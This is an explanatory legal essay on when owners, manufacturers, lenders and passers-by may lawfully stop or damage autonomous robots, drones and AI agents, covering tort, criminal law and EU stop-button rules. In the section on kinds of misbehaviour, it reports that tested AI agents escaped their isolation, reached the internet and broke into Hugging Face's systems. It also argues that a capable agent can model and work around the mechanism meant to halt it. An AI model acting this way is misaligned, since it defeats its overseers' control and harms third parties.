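# Who may lawfully disable a malfunctioning or hostile autonomous machine

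## Why disabling someone else's machine needs a legal justification

Drones, delivery robots, self-driving cars and AI agents (software that acts on computer systems with little or no human direction) increasingly work among people who neither own nor run them. When such a machine misbehaves, the person best placed to disable it, by pressing its stop button or even smashing it, may have no connection with it. Whether that person may lawfully do so depends on a mix of property law, criminal law and special statutes that varies by machine and country.

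Suppose a delivery robot turns on the pavement and pins a pedestrian against a wall, with its wheels still driving. A passer-by rings the number printed on its lid and nobody answers. Surely the passer-by may drag the robot off, tip it over or break an axle. But the robot belongs to somebody else, so the passer-by needs a legal justification for interfering with it. Different justifications allow different amounts of force and make different people pay for the damage.

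The case is invented, but it resembles a real one. In September 2023 a Starship delivery robot knocked over an employee of Arizona State University after "abruptly changing direction", according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The officer who found her on the ground with back pain filed the matter as "Information Report, No Crime". Starship's representative wanted her contact details to offer insurance information and promo codes. She has since sued, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). If a colleague had destroyed the robot to protect her, the police might well have recorded that as a crime.

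### The machine as property

Robots have owners and no rights of their own. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) start from this premise in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* and consider everyday questions, such as how hard a person may shove an office robot that has rolled over their foot. They state the premise directly in a blog post about an earlier draft, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*: "The law treats robots as property."

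The rest is ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Trespass to chattels is interference with another person's movable property, which includes robots and servers. Under the American Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that many courts follow, the owner can generally sue for this only if the interference took the machine away, harmed it, or deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time. Conversion is interference so serious that a court makes the wrongdoer pay the machine's full value, in effect forcing them to buy it.

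Damaging someone else's machine is often a crime as well. In England and Wales, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it an offence to destroy or damage another's property, intentionally or recklessly, "without lawful excuse". The German and French criminal codes contain similar offences, and American states use names like vandalism and criminal mischief. Prosecutors use these laws in cases involving autonomous machines. Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 for allegedly attacking a driverless Waymo car, and he faced possible vandalism charges, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). A New Jersey man who fired a shotgun at a drone was charged with criminal mischief and possessing a weapon for an unlawful purpose.

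### Consent, privilege and statutory power

Three things can make it lawful to disable someone else's machine: the owner's consent, a privilege open to anyone, or a power that a statute gives to named officials.

Consent is the simplest justification. A company can ask a passer-by over the phone to tip its robot over. It can also give everyone permission in advance, which is roughly what a marked emergency button does, whether the owner fits it by choice or because a safety code requires it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats the red button beside an escalator as the easiest case, because the hazard is plain and pressing the button takes neither expertise nor permission. But people don't always act when they are allowed to. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more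 than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

A privilege is a legal justification that makes an otherwise wrongful act, such as damaging property, lawful. Privileges include self-defence, defence of property, and necessity, which covers damaging property to avert a greater harm. In GE's 2016 interview *Robot Law*, Froomkin describes self-defence as an answer to what would otherwise be a claim for property damage. In practice, a passer-by who breaks a machine's axle has done something that looks like a tort and must then explain to a court why it was not one. The court will have far more time to consider the act than the passer-by had.

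Lawyers call this kind of direct action, taken without first going to a court or the police, self-help. The main argument for allowing it is that lawsuits take years and, as Open Casebook's *Trespass to Chattels* points out, no court may be available during an emergency. But Ryan Calo, a scholar of robotics law, says in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that tort law "frowns on self-help", and that a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, to someone else or perhaps to their property before they could destroy a drone without fear of a counterclaim.

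Statutes grant powers to people who hold a particular office. In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot that had allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl (CBS News, *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*, 2026). A bystander who carried off the same robot and kept it for a week would need some other legal justification. American counter-drone statutes are narrower still, since they list which agencies may bring a drone down.

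Comparing these sources of authority requires knowing, for each, who may act, what triggers the power to act, how far it extends, and what the consequences are (who pays, who risks prosecution, and who gets the machine back). The owner of the robot at the wall needs no trigger and can go as far as it likes with its own property. The passer-by needs a danger and must keep the force in some proportion to it. A police officer needs whatever finding the statute prescribes and may use only the methods it allows. Perez asks similar questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The last is a useful addition because the company with the robot's data and the pedestrian the robot is hitting rarely know the same things.

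### The ladder of intervention

The table lists the steps a person might take against someone else's machine, from least to most interference with the owner's property. For each step, it gives the usual legal position of a private person who has no justification.

| Step | What it involves | Usual legal position without a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Shouting, sounding a horn, ringing the operator | No wrong |
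| Block | Standing in the machine's way, or putting an obstacle there | No harm to the property, but a possible public-order or traffic offence |
| Press stop | Using a control that the maker provided | Rarely grounds for a claim if the pause is short and harmless |
| Take control | Steering the machine or sending it commands | Interference with property, and often a computer-access offence |
| Seize | Carrying the machine off or shutting it in | Trespass to chattels; conversion if the loss is serious; theft if the taker means to keep it |
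| Damage | Breaking a wheel, cutting a cable | Trespass to chattels, and often a crime |
| Destroy | Smashing the machine, shooting it down | Conversion, at full value, and often a crime |

These steps also apply fairly well to an AI agent that exists only as software. Blocking it means refusing its network traffic, seizing it means locking its accounts, and destroying it means deleting the software and its saved state.

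Even milder steps, such as blocking a machine's path, can lead to arrest. On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor who regularly stood in front of delivery robots. She intends to do it again, according to *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026).

Methods that do less damage to property are not always safer for people. A stop button might lock the robot's wheels with the pedestrian still behind them, in which case dragging the robot away would be safer, even though it ranks as a more serious interference with property. A drone that loses power above a crowd falls on the people below. Perez makes the same point about chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that the operators are trying to avoid.

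Sometimes people lack the technical means or the legal authority to stop a machine. When a dancing humanoid robot began knocking tableware about at a hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, in March 2026, staff had to wrestle with it, and people who saw the video asked why it had no visible off button, TechSpot reported. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was feasible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents, and mostly the legal authority for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud. The 80% probably overstates the problem, since a machine that somebody stops in time may never become a reported incident. The split between means and authority is more interesting,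 because a legal right to stop a robot is little use to a bystander who can't find a way to do it.

### What autonomy changes

Unlike a person attacked by a dog, the pedestrian at the wall may have no owner to shout at. Delivery companies employ people who watch their robots remotely and can step in when something goes wrong, as GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes. But nobody on the pavement can tell whether one of them is watching.

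Threats also do not work on a robot unless someone built it to avoid being harmed. A raised voice or fist is often enough to stop a human attacker, who would rather not get hurt. Punishment may not deter a robot either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), which considers whether AI systems might someday count as legal persons, doubts that jail would affect them as it is supposed to affect people. Deterrence therefore has to work on the owner, the maker or whoever controls the machine, and a bystander who needs to stop it immediately may run out of mild options sooner than with a human attacker.

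Anyone deciding whether to disable a machine may also have to guess what it will do next. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, contrast robots with the defendant in the old American case of *Rowe v. United States*. Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back. Anyone would have understood the step back as a sign of withdrawal, so Rowe regained the right to self-defence when the man came at him with a knife. Robots have no such shared signals, and one that reverses half a metre may be withdrawing or preparing to attack again. Even speech may not help. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) records a man trying to get a robot to stop dancing. The robot told him he need only say "stop dancing", but when he did, it replied that it couldn't stop because it wasn't dancing, and bystanders decided it was trolling him.

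A machine's capabilities are just as hard to judge from the outside. Froomkin and Colangelo trace most of the legal problems in this area to this kind of uncertainty, and would require every mobile robot to carry lights, markings that show what it can do, and a registered number. They worry that frightened people will destroy harmless machines and that courts will, quite reasonably, allow it.

Force is easier to justify against a robot than against a person because, as Zhu and colleagues put it, a robot has no intrinsic right to preserve itself. A threat too small to excuse serious violence against a person may therefore be enough to excuse wrecking a robot. But the owner still has an interest in the robot and, unlike most human attackers, may be blameless. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) raises this problem in an engineering context. It holds that a self-driving car should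 sacrifice itself rather than hit a pedestrian, and then raises the question, "whose machine is this to damage?"

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

A machine can malfunction and do harm because it is broken or mistaken. For example, on 26 October 2026 a Starship robot in Tallinn crossed a road on a red light, a city bus braked hard and hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. Starship blamed the robot's misreading on the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

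A machine can also do harm because its owner or operator wants it to. The Cologne robot may be an example. Pandey (2026), in *Germany*, reported that investigators were examining whether two young men had steered or programmed its movements, though neither faced a formal charge by mid-October. In a hijacking, a third party takes over the machine, and the owner is a victim too. Froomkin thinks that if someone hacks a self-driving car and it crashes, the hacker is responsible, and the rest is "just a question of proof".

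The newest kind is an AI agent that pursues a goal nobody meant it to have. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were being tested, and were supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no mechanical defect, and no human enemy was involved. Perez argues that the law of stopping has always assumed that people may resist a stop but machines will not, and that this kind of agent breaks that assumption. A capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it.

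The appropriate response depends on why the machine is causing trouble. If it has malfunctioned, the owner will usually want it stopped, and a phone call may be enough. If the owner is using it to attack, calling them is useless or even harmful. The owner of a hijacked machine would probably consent to stopping it but want it back intact, with the evidence still on it. With an errant agent, the company responsible may not yet know about the problem, and halting one copy may leave others running.

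Yet a bystander sees only the behaviour, which can look the same in all four cases. A robot pushing someone into a wall looks the same whether the cause is a bad sensor or a teenager with a stolen password. Experts cannot always identify the cause either. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and four days passed before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The Cupertino incident arguably fits none of the four cases, because employees said that one of them had ordered the high-energy dance by accident, according to ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026).

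For this reason, the privilege of self-defence generally depends on what a reasonable person would have believed at the time, not on what the machine was actually doing. The true cause tends to emerge later, from records the owner holds. After the Tallinn crash, the bus company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot waiting at the roadside for several minutes.

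## Owners, operators and manufacturers

An owner can stop or scrap its machine for any reason, and can authorise its staff or a hired operator to do the same. Theft does not end this right. In 2022 Russian troops took almost $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the harvesters would not start there because they had been locked remotely.

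### Where the owner's authority ends

An owner that leases out a machine hands over possession, and the law often protects the person in possession even against the owner. The German Civil Code, for instance, forbids anyone to disturb another's possession without consent or statutory permission. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a bank that leased batteries to people who owned the rest of their electric car. The court struck down, as unfair to consumers, a standard term that let the bank remotely block recharging once it had ended the lease. Blocking the battery made the whole car useless and left the driver to go to court, although normally the lessor would have to sue to get its property back.

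Other people may depend on a machine. A hospital owns its surgical robot but can't cut the power halfway through an operation, because it has taken charge of the patient and owes them reasonable care. A contract can create a similar obligation to keep a machine running. But a café that gets more customers because delivery robots serve its street will usually have no claim if the robots' owner switches them off.

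The Criminal Damage Act 1971 also contains a more serious offence for damage that endangers life, which applies even when the property is one's own. An owner who recklessly shot down its own drone above a crowd could commit this offence.

### When stopping becomes a duty

Under ordinary negligence law, a person who has created a danger, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent it from causing harm. English criminal law has a similar rule. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about a fire he had started. An operator who sees on a screen that its robot is crushing a pedestrian and leaves it running is in a similar position.

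Most disputes will probably be about what the owner knew or should have known, because negligence depends on it. A company will find it harder to plead ignorance if it constantly monitors its robots, as companies that remotely supervise self-driving cars also do, or if it prints an emergency number on them and doesn't answer calls.

Manufacturers still have duties after they sell a machine. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that believes its consumer product is dangerous must correct, withdraw or recall it immediately, and must warn consumers. American carmakers must tell owners about a safety defect and fix it free of charge, though no federal law requires private owners to bring the car in.

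The EU AI Act will go further for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes recruitment software and some AI in medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", even if no accident has occurred. The developer must also inform the deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use the system.

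### Rules that require a stop button

The main European rule on stop buttons is in the Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). On 20 January 2027, the regulation will replace an older directive that has a very similar rule. The German testing company TÜV Nord says in *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there will be no overlap period when manufacturers can choose between the two.

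Most machines must have at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode and halt the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". Once someone presses it, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may omit the device from hand-held tools and from machines where it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop them any sooner.

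The Regulation does not specify who may press an emergency stop button. If a machine has several control positions, using one must normally lock out the others, except for emergency stops, which must keep working. This makes sense for a device meant for whoever is nearest. These design rules give a stranger no express right to press the button, though marking it implies consent.

The emergency-stop rules do not apply to a machine's "travelling function", its movement from place to place. A mobile robot with an arm may therefore need an emergency stop for the arm, while other rules govern its travel. Those rules require an autonomous machine to work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it must also have a remote supervisor, who may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The Regulation may therefore guarantee a stop control to the remote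 supervisor without guaranteeing one to a pedestrian whom the machine has pinned against a wall.

The EU Machinery Regulation excludes most road vehicles, aircraft, machines designed for the military or police, and household appliances that fall under certain other EU rules. It therefore doesn't require an emergency stop button on a driverless taxi or a drone. Great Britain still has rules modelled on the older EU directive. The United States has no general equivalent and relies on workplace-safety rules for particular machines and on industry standards.

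Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them intervene, or bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These people will usually be the deployer's staff. The article does not give the same control to people affected by the system, such as a job applicant whom a recruitment system is wrongly rejecting.

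None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, Articles 14 and 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most older systems will be exempt. A developer that has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design.

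The same amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and requires the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes that manufacturers should then be able to avoid assessing the same machine twice. Until then, the relevant stop rules for an AI-driven robot are those already in the Machinery Regulation.

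### Remote disabling by sellers and lenders

The company that sold, licensed or financed a machine often has its own means of disabling it. Of these companies, lenders have the clearest legal basis for doing so. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, a lender can repossess goods after the borrower defaults, without going to court, if it can do so without a breach of the peace. It can also leave business equipment where it is and make it unusable. The Code does not expressly allow lenders to disable consumer goods, such as a family car, in this way.

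Car lenders fit vehicles with starter-interrupt devices, which let them stop a car from starting when the borrower falls behind on payments. They usually rely on the loan contract for authority to do this. In 2014 The New York Times reported that about two million American vehicles had one of these devices. A mother in Las Vegas who was three days late with a payment could not start her van to take her sick daughter to hospital, and other borrowers described cars shutting down while idling or on the road. California now requires certain dealers that finance their own sales to disclose the device, give a final warning at least 48 hours before using it, and let the buyer start the car for at least 24 hours in an emergency. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a loan servicer, USASF, alleging that it had wrongfully disabled cars at least 7,500 times.

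For software, the most detailed rules are in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that only Virginia and Maryland enacted. It covers "electronic self-help", in which a licensor cancels a customer's licence and then electronically stops the customer from using the software. The law firm Wiggin and Dana called self-help a major point of contention in the drafting.

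Section 816, in the version before the drafters amended it in 2002, bans electronic self-help in mass-market deals. In other deals, the licensor may use it only if the customer has agreed to a term allowing it, separately from accepting the licence. The licensor must then give 15 days' notice, describe the alleged breach and name someone the customer can contact. Even then, it may not go ahead if it has reason to know that the shutdown will cause substantial harm to public health or safety. Customers can recover damages for wrongful use, in some cases including losses that the licence excludes, and they can't waive these protections in advance.

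The rules for hosted services are different. If a customer seriously breaches a contract for access to a supplier's system, section 814 lets the supplier cut off access, and the limits in section 816 do not apply. Cutting off access could disable an AI agent, or a robot whose control software runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier might still be liable in negligence if someone got hurt.

The best-known European dispute is over Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag, which for years broke down, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One of those workshops, SPS, brought in the hacker group Dragon Sector. In late 2023 the group said it had found locks in the trains' software, some of which checked whether a train had spent several days at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied the allegations. After the hackers got the trains running again, Newag demanded the trains'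 removal from service on safety grounds, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*.

Newag then sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). It sought almost six million złoty, or about €1.4 million, according to mjd.id.au (2024). The copyright claim matters to anyone who wants to undo a remote lock, because finding one usually means copying and decompiling the manufacturer's software. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by switching off a function that stops the program from working properly. It is less clear whether a deliberate lock counts as an "error".

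### Disabling a buyer's machine for safety

These examples all involve money or repairs. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 5,000 delivery robots and discovers a fault that sometimes stops them from responding to pedestrians. The contracts don't mention remote shutdown, and no regulator has ordered one. May the manufacturer lawfully switch the robots off?

If a manufacturer has sold 5,000 machines that it can stop remotely, and its data shows that one of them is crushing somebody, it surely may stop that one. It can rely on the same emergency privileges as a passer-by, and a remote stop does less damage than breaking an axle. The case for switching off the other 4,999 is much weaker. They belong to the buyers, and disabling them without permission could be both a civil wrong and a computer-access offence. The danger is real, but in most cases there is still time to phone the owner.

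The manufacturer might argue that its duty to deal with unsafe products implies a power to disable them. Article 20 of the AI Act best supports this argument because it expressly mentions disabling, but it does not apply yet and does not address an owner who objects. It may never apply to delivery robots, because it is not among the AI Act provisions that the amending regulation requires the Commission to reflect in the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation defines "withdrawal", which keeps products from reaching the market, and "recall", which gets them back from users, but neither clearly covers switching off a robot that stays with its owner.

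UCITA doesn't help much either. Section 816 is about enforcing a cancelled licence, and 15 days' notice is no use in an emergency.

Samsung faced a similar problem in 2016, when some of its Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire and a number of American owners kept theirs despite a recall. In December, Samsung announced a software update that would stop the phones from charging. The mobile network Verizon initially refused to distribute the update because customers with no other phone would be unable to call for help in an emergency, but it agreed the following month. Samsung was in a stronger position than the robot manufacturer because it was already carrying out a recall with the US product-safety regulator.

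If there is no immediate danger, the manufacturer should therefore warn the owners, ask for their permission, and go to a regulator if they refuse. A clear term in the sales contract would strengthen its position, although the German battery ruling suggests that courts may strike down a broad term in a consumer contract. The manufacturer should not decide alone, because a safety argument can also serve its commercial interests. Newag, for example, made a safety argument against trains that its competitor had got running again.

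## Using force against a machine that endangers people

A passer-by has no contract with a robot's owner and usually can't stop the robot remotely. To free a pinned pedestrian, they will have to intervene physically, and the owner may sue or call the police. American and English law both protect such a rescuer, but judges developed most of the rules for fights between people. The rules suit machines fairly well, except where they require the attacker to be acting unlawfully.

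### The elements of the privilege

Section 263 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts allows a person to damage someone else's property if the damage is, or reasonably appears to be, necessary to protect anyone from serious harm. The person must actually believe that the damage is necessary, according to teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School. A vandal who kicks over a robot without knowing that it is crushing somebody therefore can't rely on this privilege.

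At common law, English courts consider whether any force was necessary and, if so, whether the amount was reasonable, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*.

Neither country requires the defender to show that the danger was real. In the wall example, the belief in danger is easy to defend because the robot is pressing on the pedestrian and its wheels are still turning. Zhu and colleagues note that American courts also consider what a defender has already been through, so someone who has just watched the same robot hit a cyclist may reasonably react sooner than someone who had not seen it.

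The harm must also be imminent, meaning happening or about to happen. A person does not have to wait to be struck first, as the CPS guidance points out, but a general fear of robots is not enough. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the retired professor arrested in Philadelphia was protesting against the whole fleet in her neighbourhood. She could hardly have claimed self-defence, because the robot she blocked was only delivering food.

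Most disputes will probably be about whether force was necessary. If a robot is rolling towards someone at walking pace, they can usually step aside. Most American states impose no duty to retreat from an attacker, and English courts treat the chance to retreat as only one factor. The usual reason is that an innocent person should not have to give way to an aggressor. That reason is weak when the threat is a delivery robot with a faulty sensor, because briefly stepping off the pavement doesn't reward an aggressor. German courts already expect people to avoid a fight with a blameless attacker, such as a small child, if they safely can. Courts elsewhere could sensibly take the same view of malfunctioning robots.

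The pinned pedestrian can't step aside, but the passer-by may have less destructive options than breaking an axle. The passer-by should press a visible stop button if it would free the pedestrian, but need not search for a hidden control while someone is being crushed, or press a button that they reasonably think will lock the wheels in place. In *Palmer v R* (1971), Lord Morris accepted that a person under attack "cannot weigh to a nicety" how much force to use.

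The High Court ruled in *Oraki v DPP* (2018), a case about obstructing the police, that a defence about reasonable force can cover acts that involve hardly any force. Pressing a button or standing in a robot's way is an act of this kind. An update to a criminal-law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018) quotes the judge's example of a driver who blocks a police car, perhaps because he thinks the officers are thugs chasing an innocent person. The driver could plead defence of another even though he touched nobody.

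### Why machines are easier to justify harming

Under the Restatement, a person may use deadly force against another person only in response to the gravest threats, so someone facing a punch normally can't respond with a gun. No comparable limit protects a robot, because it is only property, and even the loss of a €50,000 humanoid matters little compared with a crushed leg.

When someone's life is at stake, proportionality rarely limits what a rescuer may do to a machine, but the force must still be necessary. A passer-by who could free a pedestrian by lifting a robot has no privilege to smash it, however cheap it is.

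Proportion matters again when the injury is minor. If an office robot rolls over someone's foot, that person may push it off, and the owner would probably bear the cost of any dent. Beating the robot until it stops working would be hard to justify. When a machine threatens only property, courts compare the damage to the machine with the damage it threatens much more closely.

Zhu and colleagues want robotics companies to advertise that a person's safety always comes before a robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. Such statements would encourage frightened people to act sooner, and would be useful evidence that the company consented to the damage.

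### A machine commits no crime

Section 3 of England's Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone to use reasonable force "in the prevention of crime". When the attacker is human, this largely overlaps with common-law self-defence. But a robot cannot commit a crime, and if a faulty sensor made it pin a pedestrian, there may be no human criminal either. A passer-by charged with criminal damage for disabling the robot may therefore need another defence.

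| English defence | What the defender must believe | Must the belief be reasonable? | Does it cover a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of crime (section 3) | Facts that point to a crime | It must be honest, and the believed facts must give reasonable grounds to suspect a crime | Usually not |
| Common-law self-defence or defence of another | Somebody faces an unlawful attack | No, only honest | Probably |
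| Necessity, as "duress of circumstances" | Somebody faces death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Belief in the owner's consent | The owner would agree to the damage | No, only honest | Yes |

Section 3 does apply when a person uses a robot as a weapon, because an owner or hacker who steers one into a pedestrian commits a crime. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary of *R v Peter Craig Hichens* (2011), section 3 can cover force against an innocent third party to prevent someone else's crime. It should therefore also allow a defender to break a hacked robot whose owner is innocent.

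A mistaken belief might bring a malfunction within section 3. WLR Daily's *Regina v Morris (Daryl)* (2013) reports that juries must start from the facts as the defendant honestly believed them to be. Someone who thinks a teenager is steering the robot could therefore have a defence that a robotics engineer who recognises a software fault would lack. It would be strange for the right to rescue a pedestrian to depend on a mistake about why the robot is dangerous.

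Common-law self-defence is a better fit, though the case law leaves some doubt. In *DPP v Bayer* (2003), protesters attached themselves to tractors to stop the sowing of genetically modified maize. According to LCCSA's summary, the High Court held that a defender must fear an "unlawful or criminal act", and sowing the maize was neither. A prosecutor could argue that a malfunctioning robot doesn't act unlawfully either, especially if its owner took every reasonable precaution.

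The best support for using force against a dangerous machine comes from *Re A* (2000), in which the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins even though the weaker twin would die. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to stopping a six-year-old who is shooting people in a playground. The child is too young to be guilty of a crime, but the victims would still have a right to defend themselves. If they can use force against a blameless child, it would be absurd to forbid force against a machine on the ground that it is blameless.

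Section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* restates the rules on reasonable force, but it applies only to force "against a person". A court trying someone for breaking a robot would therefore have to rely on the older cases.

The defence of necessity avoids the problem because it does not require anyone to be at fault. Greenhall (2020), a barrister's handout on protest cases, reprints James Fitzjames Stephen's Victorian definition, under which the act must avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil", go no further than reasonably necessary, and do no disproportionate harm. The modern form of the defence, duress of circumstances, would protect someone who saves a pedestrian from a serious injury such as a crushed chest, but not from a minor one such as bruised toes.

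The simplest defence to criminal damage in England may be in section 5 of the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, which covers a passer-by who honestly believed the owner would have agreed to the damage if they had known the circumstances. A delivery company is unlikely to tell a jury that it would have refused. The section also has a specific defence for protecting property but none for protecting people, which is left to the general defences.

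According to *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), German self-defence requires an "unlawful attack", while the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, refers to "unlawful force" by another person. It is debatable whether either phrase covers a robot acting on its own. The answer matters more in Germany, where self-defence generally involves no proportionality test, so a defender may destroy something valuable to protect a much smaller interest.

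Most German lawyers reserve self-defence for attacks by humans. When the danger comes from a thing, section 228 of the German Civil Code lets a person damage or destroy it to protect themselves or someone else, provided the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The section dates from 1900, but it suits a dangerous robot better than anything in English law. Section 263 of the American Restatement doesn't require an attacker either, but a person who relies on it may have to pay for the damage.

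### What the law on dangerous animals adds

The law has long dealt with attackers that have no guilty mind, mostly dogs. A Pennsylvania statute allows anyone to kill a dog they see attacking a person, and exempts them from paying damages. Section 228 of the German code covers dogs as well as objects. But if the owner sets the dog on somebody, German lawyers treat it as the owner's weapon, and the more generous rules of self-defence apply. The same distinction works for robots, since one that attacks because of a sensor fault resembles a dog that bites unprompted, and one that attacks by remote control resembles a dog set on somebody by its owner.

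Dogs and robots differ in ways that affect both belief and necessity. Most people can recognise a growl but have no such experience with robots, so reasonable people will make more mistakes about robots. But a robot may have a stop button and a phone number on its lid, which give the defender more alternatives to force. A dog also feels pain, and cruelty laws restrict how people may hurt it, but neither concern applies when choosing how to stop a delivery robot.

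England's rule on killing dogs that attack livestock might be worth copying for robots. Under section 9 of the Animals Act 1971, a farmer sued for killing a dog has a defence if the dog was attacking livestock and there was no other reasonable way to stop it. The defence can also apply after the attack if the dog is still nearby, nobody has it under control, and there is no practical way to find its owner. The farmer must tell the police within 48 hours. A similar reporting rule for robots would give investigators a chance to secure the evidence before anyone repairs the machine or erases its records.

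### When the defender is wrong

In an English criminal court, a defendant can rely on an honest mistake to claim self-defence, even if the mistake was unreasonable. However, the more unreasonable the belief, the less likely a jury is to accept that the defendant really held it. A mistake caused by voluntary drunkenness doesn't count for self-defence, but it does count for a belief that the owner would consent. In *Jaggard v Dickinson* (1980), a drunk woman broke into the wrong house, thinking it was a friend's, and the High Court quashed her conviction because she honestly believed that the friend would not have minded.

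English civil courts treat mistaken self-defence more strictly than criminal courts do. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), which arose from a police raid in which an officer shot and killed an unarmed man, the House of Lords held that a mistaken belief in the need for self-defence defeats a civil claim only if the belief was reasonable. One of the judges, quoted in New Law Journal, explained that the criminal courts should not generally punish people for honest mistakes, but that civil law serves different ends. A person who unreasonably mistakes a harmless robot for a threat and smashes it might therefore be acquitted but still have to pay for it. American tort law also requires the mistake to be reasonable.

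Zhu and colleagues describe three harmless robots that might frighten someone into using force. One quietly follows a tired pedestrian home at night before overtaking them. Another is designed to try to stay in the middle of a person's field of view, so at a bus stop it seems fixated on them. The third, a legged robot, bumps into someone at a blind corner and then sits down, which is its safe mode but looks bizarre.

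The paper concludes that force would be justified in all three cases, which seems too generous. Its own test requires a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm, and fear alone does not meet it. Being followed at night is frightening, but a robot that keeps its distance gives the pedestrian time to turn round, shout or cross the road. A robot that is sitting down is even less of a threat. The bus-stop case might meet the test if the robot kept advancing after the person had backed away.

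A rescue mistaken for an attack is a harder case. Suppose a robot is dragging an unconscious man away from a gas leak, and a passer-by who thinks it is harming him breaks its arm to free him. If that belief was reasonable, the passer-by should have a defence against the robot's owner. The man might still sue the passer-by for negligence if the intervention left him in the gas. A court would then consider what a careful person would have noticed, such as ambulance markings, a spoken warning or the smell of gas.

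American courts used to be less forgiving of this kind of error. In *People v Young* (1962), a man went to help a teenager who was struggling with two strangers. The strangers were plain-clothes detectives making a lawful arrest, and New York's highest court upheld the man's conviction for assault because the teenager had no right to resist. Most states now protect a rescuer who makes a reasonable mistake.

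### Strangers may help, but usually need not

A passer-by needs no official authority or connection with the victim to intervene. Section 76 of the Restatement lets a person defend a stranger by the same means they could use to defend themselves, if they reasonably believe that the stranger has a right of self-defence and needs help. English self-defence also covers the defence of another person.

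English law is less clear on whether a stranger can plead necessity. Stephen's definition mentioned only people whom the defendant "was bound to protect", although modern judges have read the defence more broadly. Greenhall's handout includes a Scottish ruling that the defendant needs no prior relationship with the person in danger. A stranger who frees the pedestrian in London should therefore plead defence of another first, and necessity as a fallback.

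The Restatement's necessity privilege does not apply if the rescuer knows that the endangered person does not want help. For example, an engineer who is deliberately testing a robot's grip on her own arm can tell a passer-by to leave the robot alone.

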